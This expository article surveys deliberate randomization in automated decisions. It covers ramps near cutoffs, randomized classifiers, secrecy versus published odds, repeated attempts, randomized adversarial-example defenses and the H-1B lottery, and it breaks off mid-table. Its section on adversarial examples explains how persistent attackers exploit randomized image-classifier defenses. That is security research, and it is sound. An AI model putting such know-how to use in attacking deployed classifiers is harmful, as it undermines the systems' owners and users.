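# Deliberate randomization in AI decision rules: effects on gaming and correlated failure

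## What it means to randomize a decision rule

Deliberate randomization means putting chance into a decision, with probabilities that the decision-maker has chosen. The practice is older than machine learning. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, point to lotteries for places at public schools and medical schools and for scarce COVID-19 treatments. Randomization matters more now that organizations let models decide who gets a loan, an interview or an inspection, because a model can apply the same rule to everyone. This consistency has merits, but it also causes two problems: gaming and correlated failure.

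Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 1 to 100, and those at 50 or above will repay while the rest will not. Approving everyone from 50 up produces no mistakes if nobody reacts to the rule. But an applicant at 48 who learns the cutoff can move money between accounts and reach 50 without becoming any likelier to repay. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) analyzes this kind of score with university admissions in mind. Let acceptance be worth 1 to the applicant and let each extra point cost a third. Anyone one or two points short will then close the gap, and the lender will approve people at 48 and 49 who will default. Raising the cutoff to 52 keeps out the applicant at 49, who would now need three points, at a cost equal to the value of the loan. The lender's decisions are accurate again, but creditworthy applicants at 50 and 51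 must now inflate their scores to get a loan.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed records from pymetrics, a vendor that sells screening models to employers. Applicants played online games, and a model used their play to give them a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2 percent of the applicants to a position. If ten employers each rejected the other 41.8 percent and judged independently, about one applicant in 6,000 would fail at all ten. If all ten used the same model on the same game results, 41.8 percent would fail at all ten, because each applicant would get the same result every time. Among people who actually applied to ten positions, 4 percent failed at all ten, still more than chance would predict.

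This arithmetic holds each employer's cutoff fixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed instead, a shared model can change who ends up without work but not how many people do.

### Terms and the order of play

A *decision rule* uses what the decision-maker knows about a case to assign it an outcome, or a probability of each outcome. Here, f(x) is the probability that the rule accepts a person with features x. The lender's model condenses those features into a single number, the *score*, and the rule accepts people whose score is at or above a *cutoff*, so f(x) is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. A randomized rule gives at least some people a probability of acceptance strictly between 0 and 1. The *selection rate* is the share of people the rule accepts, which is k/n when n people compete for k places.

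*Gaming* means changing what the rule observes about a case without changing the quality it is meant to measure. Moving money between accounts is an example, whereas paying off a debt may be a real improvement. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that different decision-makers make about the same cases more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. One source is *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is the more accurate choice for any one user alone. The opposite, in which decision-makers use different algorithms, is *polyculture*.

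Research on gaming is called *strategic classification*, and it usually models gaming as a leader-follower game, also known as a Stackelberg game. The decision-maker leads by publishing a rule. Each person then changes their features from x to x′ if the gain in acceptance probability, f(x′) − f(x), exceeds the cost of the change. A sensible decision-maker anticipates this response when choosing the rule. Publishing the rule may help people game it, but Braverman and Garg regard secrecy as impractical because details leak over time and the public increasingly wants such algorithms to be transparent.

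The set-up depends on *commitment*, the decision-maker's ability to bind itself to a published rule even when it would later gain by breaking the rule. Randomization makes this commitment harder to keep. If no one games their score because of the published odds, the lender would then do best to drop the lottery and apply a sharp cutoff at 50. Applicants who expect the lender to do this will game their scores after all.

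When a decision rule is randomized, one must also say whether a decision is being judged before the draw (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). If ten applicants with equal scores draw lots for one job, each has a one-in-ten chance ex ante, but ex post one has the job and nine do not. Deterrence works ex ante, because people consider the odds when they decide whether to game the rule. Complaints tend to come ex post, when an applicant who scored 51 and lost the draw learns that someone who scored 50 won.

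### Four places for chance

**The outcome near a cutoff.** The lender can replace the sudden jump at 50 with a gradual rise in the chance of approval, from one in three at 50 to two in three at 51 and certainty at 52 and above. An extra point then adds at most a one-in-three chance of a loan. In the example above, inflating a score by one point costs a third of the loan's value to the applicant, so nobody gains by doing it. However, some applicants at 50 and 51 who would have repaid are refused. A *partial lottery* applies the same idea to choosing among candidates by accepting the strongest, rejecting the weakest and drawing lots among the rest.

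**The choice of model.** In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), the decision-maker publishes a set of models with a probability for each, then uses those probabilities to draw a model for each person. With a single score, this can again make the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score. For example, if the cutoff is equally likely to be 50, 51 or 52, an applicant at 51 has two chances in three. With many features, randomizing can do more, because the changes that get a person past one model may not work on another. Geary and Gouk show that the best randomized rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, since a randomized rule may put all its probability on one model. They also show that it is strictly more accurate if gaming leaves even the best fixed rule with some errors and there are two equally good fixed rules such that no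 response is optimal against both.

It also matters whether people learn the result of the draw before they respond. In Geary and Gouk's scheme, they know only the odds. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) contrasts this with a version in which the decision-maker reveals the drawn model first, and reports an earlier finding that revealing it can help a decision-maker who learns from one person after another. The number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule may keep growing in proportion to the number of people if the draw is hidden, but can grow more slowly if it is revealed.

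**The choice of whom to check.** A decision-maker can accept most reports without checking them and verify a random few. The *audit probability* is the chance that the decision-maker checks a given report or action against the truth. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) opens with a driver at an empty intersection who wants to run the stop sign but worries that a patrol officer may be watching. If running the sign saves the driver an amount s and the fine is F, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that an officer is watching exceeds s/F. If the fine is 200 times the saving, an officer at slightly more than one crossing in 200 is enough to make stopping the better choice.

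**The choice of what to test.** In Hedden and Raghavan's model of effort, gaming works best against a single evaluation, because it raises one measure a lot and leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises all of them a little. Suppose there are five possible tests, and a month of drilling adds 10 points on one of them, while a month of study adds 3 points on each. A candidate who knows which test the employer will use will drill for it. If the employer picks the test at random, drilling adds 2 points on average and study adds 3. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about averaging the scores of many algorithms. Averaging is better than a random draw where it is feasible, because it has the same average effect and a candidate's result doesn't depend on which test is drawn.

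### Deliberate chance and accidental noise

Many automated decisions already vary by chance unintentionally. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, distinguish this sampling from variation that arises on the servers because of how requests are grouped, numerical routines or a change of model version. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, can make the sampling repeatable, but it usually cannot remove the server variation when an outside company runs the model.

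The effect on hiring can be large. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had several models score the same 572 CVs seven times, then compared each run's five-person shortlists with shortlists based on average scores. On average, a run left out 18 percent of the people on the average-score shortlists with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 percent with GPT-6 Luna. Ties at the cutoff explain part of this. Verdicts of fit or not fit varied less, differing from a CV's most common verdict in 1.7 percent of cases with Sol and 5.6 percent with Luna.

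Rounding differences alone can change a decision. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a language model's weights, the records and the cutoff fixed and changed only how the processor rounded numbers. This flipped 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another. Of the people affected on either chip, only about 38 percent were affected on both. A decision can flip only when the score's distance from the cutoff is smaller than the numerical error, so this noise affects people near the cutoff, as a partial lottery does, but nobody chose the odds.

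Training also adds variation, because equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) proposes a measure of how consistently different models classify each person.

Accidental noise is a poor substitute for deliberate randomization. Nobody has published its odds, so applicants cannot weigh them when deciding whether to game the rule. The amount of noise can also change when an organization switches suppliers. In the test by Ul Haq and colleagues, one model built to output decisions directly gave identical shortlists in every run. Training noise comes from a seed that is drawn once, and the finished model then stays fixed, so ten employers who license that model share the result of that draw, including its mistakes.

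### Why a coin flip does not help by itself

A lone lender whose applicants do not react to its rule cannot raise its expected accuracy by randomizing. If rule A decides 80 percent of applicants correctly and rule B 70 percent, flipping a fair coin between them for each applicant gives an expected accuracy of 75 percent. Weighting the coin toward A brings the figure closer to 80 but never above it, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Any randomized rule is a mixture of fixed rules, so at least one of those fixed rules is always at least as accurate as the mixture.

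The same reasoning works for one applicant at a time. Let h be the probability that the applicant repays and p the probability that the lender approves. The decision is right with probability

ph + (1 − p)(1 − h) = (1 − h) + p(2h − 1).

For a given applicant, this formula is linear in p, so the best choice is certain approval if h is above one half and certain refusal if h is below. At exactly one half, every p does equally well. If a default costs more than a missed good loan, the dividing point moves up, but the formula is still linear. A fair coin is right half the time whatever h is, so using one instead of the better certain decision lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points for an applicant with h = 0.9 and by 2 points for one with h = 0.52. This is why most proposals confine the lottery to cases near the cutoff.

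Icard states the argument for any decision-maker who maximizes expected utility. Its main assumption, which Icard makes explicit, is that the choice of strategy does not cause the state of the world to change. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your strategy before moving. Such an opponent beats you every time if you always play rock, but cannot exploit a strategy that plays all three moves with equal probability. Applicants who read a published rule are in the opponent's position. Icard also argues that randomizing can help an agent with limited memory even when there is no opponent, but an organization that keeps full records of its cases gains little from this.

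For such an organization, any benefit from randomizing must come from something the proof leaves out. One possible source is people's reactions to the rule, which the sloped cutoff, the random audit and the random test all rely on. Another is the presence of other decision-makers, since the proof covers only one employer's mistakes, regardless of whether nine others make the same ones. By randomizing, ten employers might each give up a little accuracy but leave fewer people rejected by all ten.

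A third reason to randomize is to learn. A lender that refuses everyone who scores below 50 never finds out which of them would have repaid, and approving a few at random would supply the missing data. Icard compares this to trying an unfamiliar dish at a restaurant, which may be worth a worse meal tonight if the diner will return many times. The case for randomizing is weaker here, since a careful planner could choose which applicants to approve without it.

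Fairness can justify a lottery even when it makes decisions less accurate. Jain and colleagues, following the philosopher John Broome, argue that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan, however, doubt that this applies to jobs, where some candidates are better qualified than others.

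## Random acceptance near the cutoff as a deterrent to score gaming

Raising the chance of acceptance gradually with the score stops gaming only if the benefit of each extra point is no greater than the money or effort needed to gain it. A gentler rise also causes more wrong decisions near the cutoff, so the lender wants the steepest rise that still stops gaming.

### How steep the rise can be

Braverman and Garg describe each person by a single feature x, such as a credit score. The function h(x) gives the probability that someone with feature x is qualified, and c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′, as a fraction of the value of a loan. Lowering x is free, and a direct move never costs more than the same move made in stages.

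People move only when the gain in f(x), their chance of acceptance, exceeds this cost, so nobody moves if, for every pair of scores,

f(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′).

Under the slope condition, if each extra point costs the applicant a third of the loan's value, the chance of acceptance can rise by at most a third per point, so going from 0 to 1 takes at least three points. If each point costs a tenth of the loan's value, it takes at least ten.

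Braverman and Garg judge a rule by its *efficiency*, which is its accuracy minus the average cost of gaming by qualified people. One wrong decision therefore counts as much as one qualified person wasting the full value of a loan. They leave out what unqualified people spend on gaming.

### A worked ramp

Suppose the lender in the earlier example, whose applicants are qualified at scores of 50 and above, has one applicant at each score from 1 to 100. The cutoff of 52 prevents every mistake, but the applicants at 50 and 51 have to raise their scores to reach it. Each point costs a third of a loan's value, so together they spend the value of one loan, and efficiency is 1 − 1/100 = 0.990. A cutoff of 53 is worse because applicants waste just as much and the one at 50 is shut out.

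Now suppose the lender rejects everyone scoring 48 or below, accepts the applicant at 49 with probability 1/3 and the applicant at 50 with probability 2/3, and accepts everyone scoring 51 or above. No applicant gains by raising their score, because the higher chance of approval is never worth more than what it takes to get the extra points. The lender wrongly approves the applicant at 49 a third of the time and wrongly rejects the applicant at 50 equally often. This averages two thirds of a mistake per 100 applicants, for an efficiency of 0.9933.

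| Rule | Expected mistakes per 100 | Gaming cost to qualified applicants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 50 | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Cutoff at 51 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.987 |
| Cutoff at 52 | 0 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Ramp from 49 to 51 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.993 |

Before the draw, no applicant is worse off than under the cutoff at 52. The applicant at 49 had no chance and now has one in three. The applicant at 50 used to pay two thirds for a loan, for a net gain of one third, and now has a two-in-three chance for free. The applicant at 51 saves a third. The lender is worse off because its decisions are no longer perfect. One time in three, the draw also leaves the applicant at 50, who is qualified, without a loan and worse off than under the old rule, when paying would have secured one.

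The ramp is better overall only if applicants' gaming costs are given enough weight. If those costs are multiplied by a fraction β, the cutoff at 52 has a value of 1 − 0.01β, while the ramp has a value of 0.9933 regardless of β, so the ramp is better only when β is above two thirds. A lender that cares only about its own accuracy would keep the cutoff at 52.

Braverman and Garg's Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For costs of this kind, the highest possible efficiency is always within reach of some rule under which nobody games. The proof starts from any rule f and builds a new one, g, by giving each person at their true score the best net result they could have had under f:

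g(x) = the largest value of f(y) − c(x, y) over all scores y.

The new rule meets the slope condition. A qualified person may have a lower chance of acceptance than before, but the drop is never larger than the gaming cost they no longer incur. An unqualified person's chance is no higher than it was with gaming under f, so accuracy on unqualified people cannot fall. Efficiency is therefore at least as high under g as under f. Applying this recipe to the cutoff at 51 gives the ramp in the table, and no rule does better in this example. The theorem can fail if gaming costs are weighted less than accuracy.

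When gaming is cheap, the best ramp is longer and less accurate. If raising a score by one point cost a tenth of the loan's value, the chance of acceptance would climb from 0 at a score of 45 to 1 at 55, and the rule would make 2.5 mistakes per 100 applicants. Random audits and other measures that make scores more expensive to fake allow a steeper ramp with fewer mistakes.

### When the ramp is also more accurate

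The cutoff at 52 produces no errors because scores can go above 50 and everyone is equally good at gaming them. If either condition fails, a lottery can be more accurate than any fixed cutoff.

Braverman and Garg show how a cutoff can run out of room to rise, using a test of intelligence that counts the books in a person's study. As books get cheaper, the required number rises until it exceeds what a study can hold. In their simplest version, half the population scores 1 and half scores 2. Only people at 2 are qualified, and moving up takes effort equivalent to a 0.5 chance of acceptance. Any fixed rule ends up accepting everyone or no one, so it is right half the time. Accepting everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1 stops the gaming, because moving up would raise the chance of acceptance by only 0.5, and the rule is right 75 percent of the time.

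Differences in gaming among applicants are probably the more common problem. If half the applicants at each score in the 100-score example never game, a cutoff of 52 shuts out the honest applicants at 50 and 51. A cutoff of 50 lets in the gamers at 48 and 49, and a cutoff of 51 lets in the gamers at 49 and shuts out the honest applicants at 50. Each of these cutoffs makes one mistake per 100 applicants, and other cutoffs make more. The ramp still makes two thirds of a mistake per 100 applicants, because gamers and honest applicants behave alike under it. Even a lender that ignores applicants' costs should now prefer the ramp.

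Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, reach a similar conclusion about graded outcomes, such as the size of a loan. In their model the observed score is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the person's natural score, γ is their gaming ability, m measures how easy the score is to inflate, and β is the weight the lender puts on the score. The lender wants the outcome to match η. A heavier weight provokes more gaming, and because people differ in γ, more gaming makes the score a worse guide to η.

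In their main numerical example, m is 1 and η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. A lender that expects no gaming sets the weight β at 1 and has an average squared error of 1, no better than if it had ignored the score. If the lender keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, it settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.318. It does best by committing to a weight of about 0.59, which lowers the error to 0.289. The lender doesn't need a lottery here, because a loan can be of any size. A yes-or-no decision has no intermediate sizes, so it can be made less sensitive to the score only through the probability of a yes.

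The advice can reverse if gaming ability is itself valuable. A student who is good at preparing for a test may also be good at preparing for university exams. In the same example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the decision-maker wants to measure, the decision-maker should put more weight on the score than a re-estimated rule like the 0.68 one would.

### Binding the lender to its odds

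Braverman and Garg's Theorem 2 shows that a lender will always be tempted to return to a sharp cutoff if a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule. At a given score, a lottery is as accurate as accepting or rejecting everyone only if applicants with that score are as likely to be qualified as not. If that were true at every score where the lender uses a lottery, the lender could reject everyone at those scores without losing accuracy, and a fixed rule would match the lottery. So a lottery that beats every fixed rule must include at least one score at which the lender would rather accept everyone or reject everyone.

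In the example with two scores, the lender could raise its accuracy from 75 to 100 percent by refusing everyone who scores 1, but only once. The next applicants at 1 would pay to raise their scores, and accuracy would fall to 50 percent. Frankel and Kartik's lender faces the same choice. After committing to a weight of 0.59, it would do best to switch to 0.74, which would cut its error from 0.289 to 0.258 until applicants learned of the change.

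Competition makes the commitment harder. When there are many lenders, one that uses the flatter rule barely reduces gaming and makes worse decisions than its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore think a competitive market would probably settle on the re-estimated weight, and that a government might impose the flatter rule. Braverman and Garg add that when people can apply to several lenders, as when they can apply repeatedly to one, their overall chance of acceptance depends on how many applications they make, so the lenders would have to coordinate their acceptance probabilities.

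Braverman and Garg replace commitment with noise in the score. Suppose the lender sees only each person's true score plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and applies a fixed cutoff to the sum. The chance of acceptance then rises smoothly with the true score, with a maximum slope of 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. If raising the score by one point costs a third of the loan's value, a standard deviation of 1.2 points is enough to meet the slope condition. The lender cannot go back on this lottery because it never sees the true score. Braverman and Garg suggest that a regulator could create a similar effect by restricting the information lenders receive.

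Noise can also make the results fairer. Braverman and Garg compare two groups that have identical qualifications but differ in how hard it is for them to game the score. Without noise, the single cutoff with the highest overall accuracy is less accurate for the minority than for the majority, whichever group finds gaming easier, provided the difference in difficulty isn't extreme. With enough noise to deter the group that finds gaming easier, nobody games and decisions are equally accurate for both groups. Total accuracy can rise too. In one example with groups of equal size, gaining a point is ten times as hard for one group as for the other. Compared with refusing everyone, the score without noise achieves 88 percent of the improvement that would be possible if nobody could game, and the noisy score achieves 91 percent.

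Unlike a ramp, normal noise has no upper limit, so it occasionally causes people well above the cutoff to be refused. With a standard deviation of 1.2, someone three points above the cutoff is refused about once in 160 tries. In economics, Frankel and Kartik cite Perez-Richet and Skreta (2018) on the benefits of noisy tests when the people tested can manipulate them.

### Drawing a rule from a published set

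Geary and Gouk prove that drawing a model for each applicant strictly improves accuracy under the two conditions already given: the best fixed rule makes mistakes, and two equally good fixed rules share no optimal response. They expect such pairs of rules to exist when features are redundant, because different rules can then rely on different features.

Suppose a lender can check only one of two documents. Unqualified applicants have neither, and faking one costs 0.6 of the loan's value. If the lender always checks the same document, every unqualified applicant fakes it and gets in. If a coin toss decides which document to check, faking one buys half a chance for 0.6 and faking both costs 1.2, so nobody fakes anything. (A lender able to check both could require both and do equally well without the coin.)

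The proof of the theorem works in the same way. A fair coin toss decides between two of the best fixed rules, so the error rate is the average of the two rules' error rates under the response people choose. That response cannot be optimal against both rules. The proof then assumes that a response that is not optimal against a rule raises that rule's error rate less than the optimal response would. This step requires that whatever is best for applicants is worst for the lender, which the two conditions do not guarantee. That assumption is reasonable when only unqualified people change their features, but it fails when qualified people also have to change something to be accepted.

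A small counterexample, adapted from *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023), shows the difference. Applicants have a neutral, type A or type B profile. Switching between neutral and either type costs 0.6. Switching from A to B requires going through neutral, so it costs 1.2. Of 100 applicants, 60 are neutral and qualified, 20 are type A and unqualified, and 20 are type B and unqualified. The lender has only two rules: accept type A alone, or accept type B alone.

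Under the first rule, all 60 qualified applicants switch to type A and get loans, as do the 20 unqualified applicants who were already type A. The lender is right about 80 of the 100 applicants. The second rule gives the same result with the types reversed, so both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold. But if the lender tosses a fair coin to choose between the rules, a qualified applicant would have to pay 0.6 for a 50 percent chance of a loan. All 60 stay neutral and get no loan, the other 40 get loans half the time, and accuracy falls to 20 percent. No mixture of the two rules, whatever the odds, is right more than 80 percent of the time.

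Geary and Gouk's weaker result, that the best randomized rule is never worse than the best fixed one, still stands. They also show that a randomized rule learned from data approaches the best randomized rule about as fast as a learned fixed rule approaches the best fixed one. A lottery would help in the counterexample if the lender had more rules to choose from. The lender could then accept every neutral applicant and 40 percent of the others. Switching to neutral would raise the chance of acceptance by 0.6, which only offsets the 0.6 an applicant loses by switching, so nobody would move and the lender would be right 84 percent of the time. Choosing a lottery by the slope condition, as here, is safer than tossing a coin between the best fixed rules.

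### Announcing the draw before people respond

The ramp in the worked example is equivalent to a cutoff drawn with equal chances from 49, 50 and 51. Drawing the cutoff at random deters gaming only if applicants commit to their scores before they learn the cutoff. If the lender announces it first, applicants game that cutoff. Three unqualified applicants get in when it is 49, two when it is 50 and one when it is 51, for an average of two mistakes per 100 instead of two thirds of a mistake.

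Ahmadi and colleagues give the opposite advice for a different problem. Their lender does not know which rule is best and has to learn from applicants who arrive one at a time. An adversary sees the lender's odds and picks the worst next applicant. The available profiles form a star, with a neutral profile in the middle and many types around it, and each candidate rule accepts one type. If the draw stays hidden and switching profiles costs slightly more than half the value of acceptance, the adversary can make the lender wrong about a quarter of the time. With 20 types and 1,000 applicants, that means about 250 mistakes, while the best of the 20 rules would have made at most 50. This result holds for any odds the lender chooses, including odds that give nobody a reason to switch, and Ahmadi and colleagues present it as a limit on Braverman and Garg's approach.

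Announcing the drawn rule helps this lender in two ways. First, qualified applicants know which profile to adopt, so they no longer miss out by guessing wrong or by deciding that half a chance isn't worth the effort. Second, the lender can occasionally draw a rule that accepts everyone. The applicant in that round has no reason to change their features, so the lender sees the true ones and can work out how every candidate rule would have performed.

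*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* improves on these methods. When the draw is announced, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule can be kept from growing faster than the square root of the number of applicants, the same rate as in ordinary online learning, where nobody games. Four times as many applicants then means about twice as many extra mistakes. In the simpler case where one of n candidate rules is perfect, the method accepts whoever applies in a given round with probability √(log n / T), where T is the number of applicants. For 20 rules and 1,000 applicants, that is about one round in 18, which would be expensive for a lender if many of those applicants default.

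A lender that already knows its applicants and wants to stop unqualified people from inflating their scores should keep the draw hidden until the scores are in. Announcing it makes more sense when the lender is still learning and qualified applicants need to adapt to the rule. The one-quarter error result also depends on an adversary choosing each applicant, which is not how ordinary loan applicants arrive.

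### Secrecy compared with published odds

A lender could also create uncertainty by keeping a fixed rule secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when applicants have to guess the rule from examples, minus the error rate when the lender publishes it. They assume that the lender chose its rule expecting applicants to game it.

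That expectation makes secrecy harmful. A lender that sets its cutoff at 52 is relying on qualified applicants at 50 and 51 to inflate their scores. If the cutoff is secret and a qualified applicant at 50 guesses that it is 51, the applicant pays a third to reach 51 and gets no loan, despite being willing to pay for 52. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose outcome depends on whether the rule is public gets accepted when it is public and refused when it is secret. Secrecy can still help the lender if enough of these people are unqualified, and the price of opacity is then negative.

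The experiments suggest that keeping a decision rule secret can make it much less accurate. Ghalme and colleagues tested a classifier designed to withstand gaming on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and by about four points even when each had seen 4,096. In a simulation with normally distributed scores, accuracy was still about 30 points lower after applicants' guesses about the rule had become nearly right. People who game a rule tend to stop just past where they think the boundary is, so a small error in their guess can change the outcome in many cases.

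Secrecy also favors people with good connections. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to model what each user could learn from friends' results. One user would have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all of their contacts had been refused. The user drew the wrong lesson, changed several features and was turned down. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research by Bechavod and colleagues on how unequal access to past decisions leads to unfair outcomes between groups. It also credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that a lender can gain accuracy by publishing its rule.

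Published odds avoid most of these problems. Every applicant has the same information, and if the odds meet the slope condition, a qualified applicant has nothing to work out or change. A leak also does less damage because the rule is already public. The lender has to keep only the individual draws secret, and only until applicants submit their features.

### Applicants and workers who dislike risk

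The slope condition assumes that applicants value a two-in-three chance of a loan at exactly two thirds of a loan. Risk-averse applicants value it at less, which can make gaming worthwhile again. On the worked ramp, an applicant at 50 can pay a third of the loan's value to reach 51 and be certain of acceptance. If the cost is in money, paying leaves two thirds of the loan's value for sure, while staying at 50 offers the same amount on average but with a risk of getting nothing. Any risk-averse applicant would pay. By the same reasoning, an applicant at 49 would pay two thirds for certainty, and the lender would then approve someone unqualified.

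The lender can prevent this by making the last steps of the ramp smaller. Suppose applicants' satisfaction grows with the square root of their wealth, and their other wealth equals the value of the loan. Raising the chances of acceptance to 0.38 at a score of 49 and 0.71 at 50 is then enough to stop the gaming, and expected mistakes per 100 rise only from 0.667 to 0.67. But the lender has to know roughly how much its applicants dislike risk. If gaming takes time and effort that people weigh separately from money, the original slope condition still works.

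Risk-averse applicants dislike the uncertainty of a draw, but most would still prefer the ramp to the cutoff at 52. Under the cutoff, an applicant at 50 is left with a third of the loan's value after gaming. That applicant would prefer the cutoff only if they would rather have a certain third of the loan's value than a two-in-three chance of all of it.

In workplace incentive schemes, by contrast, randomization can be effective because workers dislike risk. Frankel and Kartik cite Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), who study how randomized rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort when a job has several tasks. Deliberate uncertainty about what will be rewarded is called *strategic opacity*.

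A worker has 100 hours to divide between two tasks. An hour produces 1.2 units on task A or 1 unit on task B, and the employer wants both done. If pay is the average of the two outputs, the worker spends every hour on A and earns 60. If the employer instead pays for the output of only one task, chosen by a coin toss at the end, a worker who cares only about average pay still spends every hour on A, because the average has not changed. A worker with square-root utility and no other income hedges, spending about 55 hours on A and 45 on B.

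The employer gets the balance it wanted, but the worker is worse off. The worker now receives either about 65 or about 45, and values this gamble as much as a guaranteed 55, compared with 60 under the old scheme. To keep the worker as well off as before, the employer would need to raise pay rates by about 9 percent.

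## Repeated attempts and multiple entries

A lottery near the cutoff can stop people from inflating their scores, but it gives them a reason to apply again. Under a fixed rule, an applicant who resubmits the same information gets the same answer. If each application instead gets a fresh draw with a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 10 percent chance of success per try becomes 41 percent after five tries and 88 percent after 20. On the ramp worked out earlier, five free tries raise the unqualified applicant's chance at 49 from one in three to 87 percent, so the ramp works almost like a cutoff at 49.

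The lender could lower the odds of approval to allow for repeated attempts. To limit the applicant who scores 49 to a one-in-three chance over five tries, it would approve each try with a probability of 7.8 percent. But then an honest applicant with the same score who applies only once has just a 7.8 percent chance.

If acceptance is worth 1 and each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, someone who stops at the first success gains p − c on average from each try. Past failures don't change this, so if the first try is worth making, so is every later one. But when all the entries are made at once, the nth matters only if all the others fail, so it adds just p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ in expected value, which eventually falls below c.

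Accidental noise is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If verdicts changed at the 5.6 percent rate that Ul Haq and colleagues found for GPT-6 Luna, a rejected applicant would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in 20 submissions. Applying to many employers also gives an applicant many tries, unless the employers share a vendor whose model gives the same answer each time.

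### Randomized defenses in machine learning

An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photo, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Some defenses add random noise to each input before classifying it, in the hope that an attacker can't plan around noise that keeps changing. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images. They began with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. For comparison, they built a version that uses the same noise every time.

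Their attacker submits the same image until the classifier makes a mistake. To measure the effect, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and calculated how often the defense would be right several times in a row. The randomized version's accuracy kept falling as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level. The randomized version was also less robust than the fixed one at every setting tested, including the 100-copy vote that its designers had used.

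Suppose both versions are right 90 percent of the time on a first try, and the randomized one has the same 90 percent chance on every image each time it is tried. After 20 tries per image, the randomized version has made at least one mistake on about 88 percent of images, while the fixed one has made mistakes on only 10 percent. The fixed version gets that 10 percent wrong on every try, including the first, so it is no safer against an attacker with a single try.

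Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who knows the defense in full and tailors the image to it. With smoothing, the random and fixed versions did equally well once about five copies were in the vote. A second defense, which uses a trained model to nudge noisy images back toward normal ones, did about as well with fixed noise as with random noise. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88 percent with fresh noise and 67 percent with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83 percent, and using three matched the accuracy of fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the clean-up step, but the large 21-point loss with one fixed pattern gives a defender using DiffPure reason to keep a little variation.

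Fixing the noise can also undermine randomized smoothing's mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image will not alter the answer. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker knows the noise in advance.

Randomness also makes a defense harder to evaluate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random draws. A million test runs have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure. By the same calculation, attackers who together make a billion attempts have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one.

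Noise can also hide a weakness by interfering with the search for it, and evaluators often have to build a special test for each kind of randomness. Lucas and colleagues show how misleading such interference can be, using a defense that isn't random. Without the defense, one run of a standard search found 92 percent of the images that any of their methods could get misclassified. With the defense, it found 63 percent, while a check of evenly spaced points found 95 percent, which shows that the weak spots were still there but harder to find. The evenly spaced check relies on the classifier giving the same answer each time, so they recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also test a fixed version. A lender that publishes its odds is easier to evaluate, because the evaluator can inspect the probabilities directly.

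The percentages from 2023 may not hold for current systems, but the repeated-tries formula applies to any model that makes a fresh random draw on each try. More recent theory is more favorable to randomized classifiers because it leaves out retries. For example, Geary and Gouk's 2025 scheme gives each person one draw.

### The H-1B lottery

For four years, the United States ran a visa lottery with a flaw that let multiple entries improve a worker's chances. The H-1B visa lets American employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require a specialized degree. Congress caps new H-1B workers at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 with advanced degrees from American universities. When demand is higher, the government draws lots. Employers used to prepare a full petition before the draw. From 2020, they could enter by filing a short online registration for $10 and prepare the petition only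 if they won. Any number of employers could register the same worker, and each registration was entered separately in the draw.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the results in October 2023, when it proposed a change. The last column gives the chance of winning in the first round of the draw.

| Fiscal year | Registrations | Workers | Workers with two or more registrations | Most for one worker | Chance with one registration |
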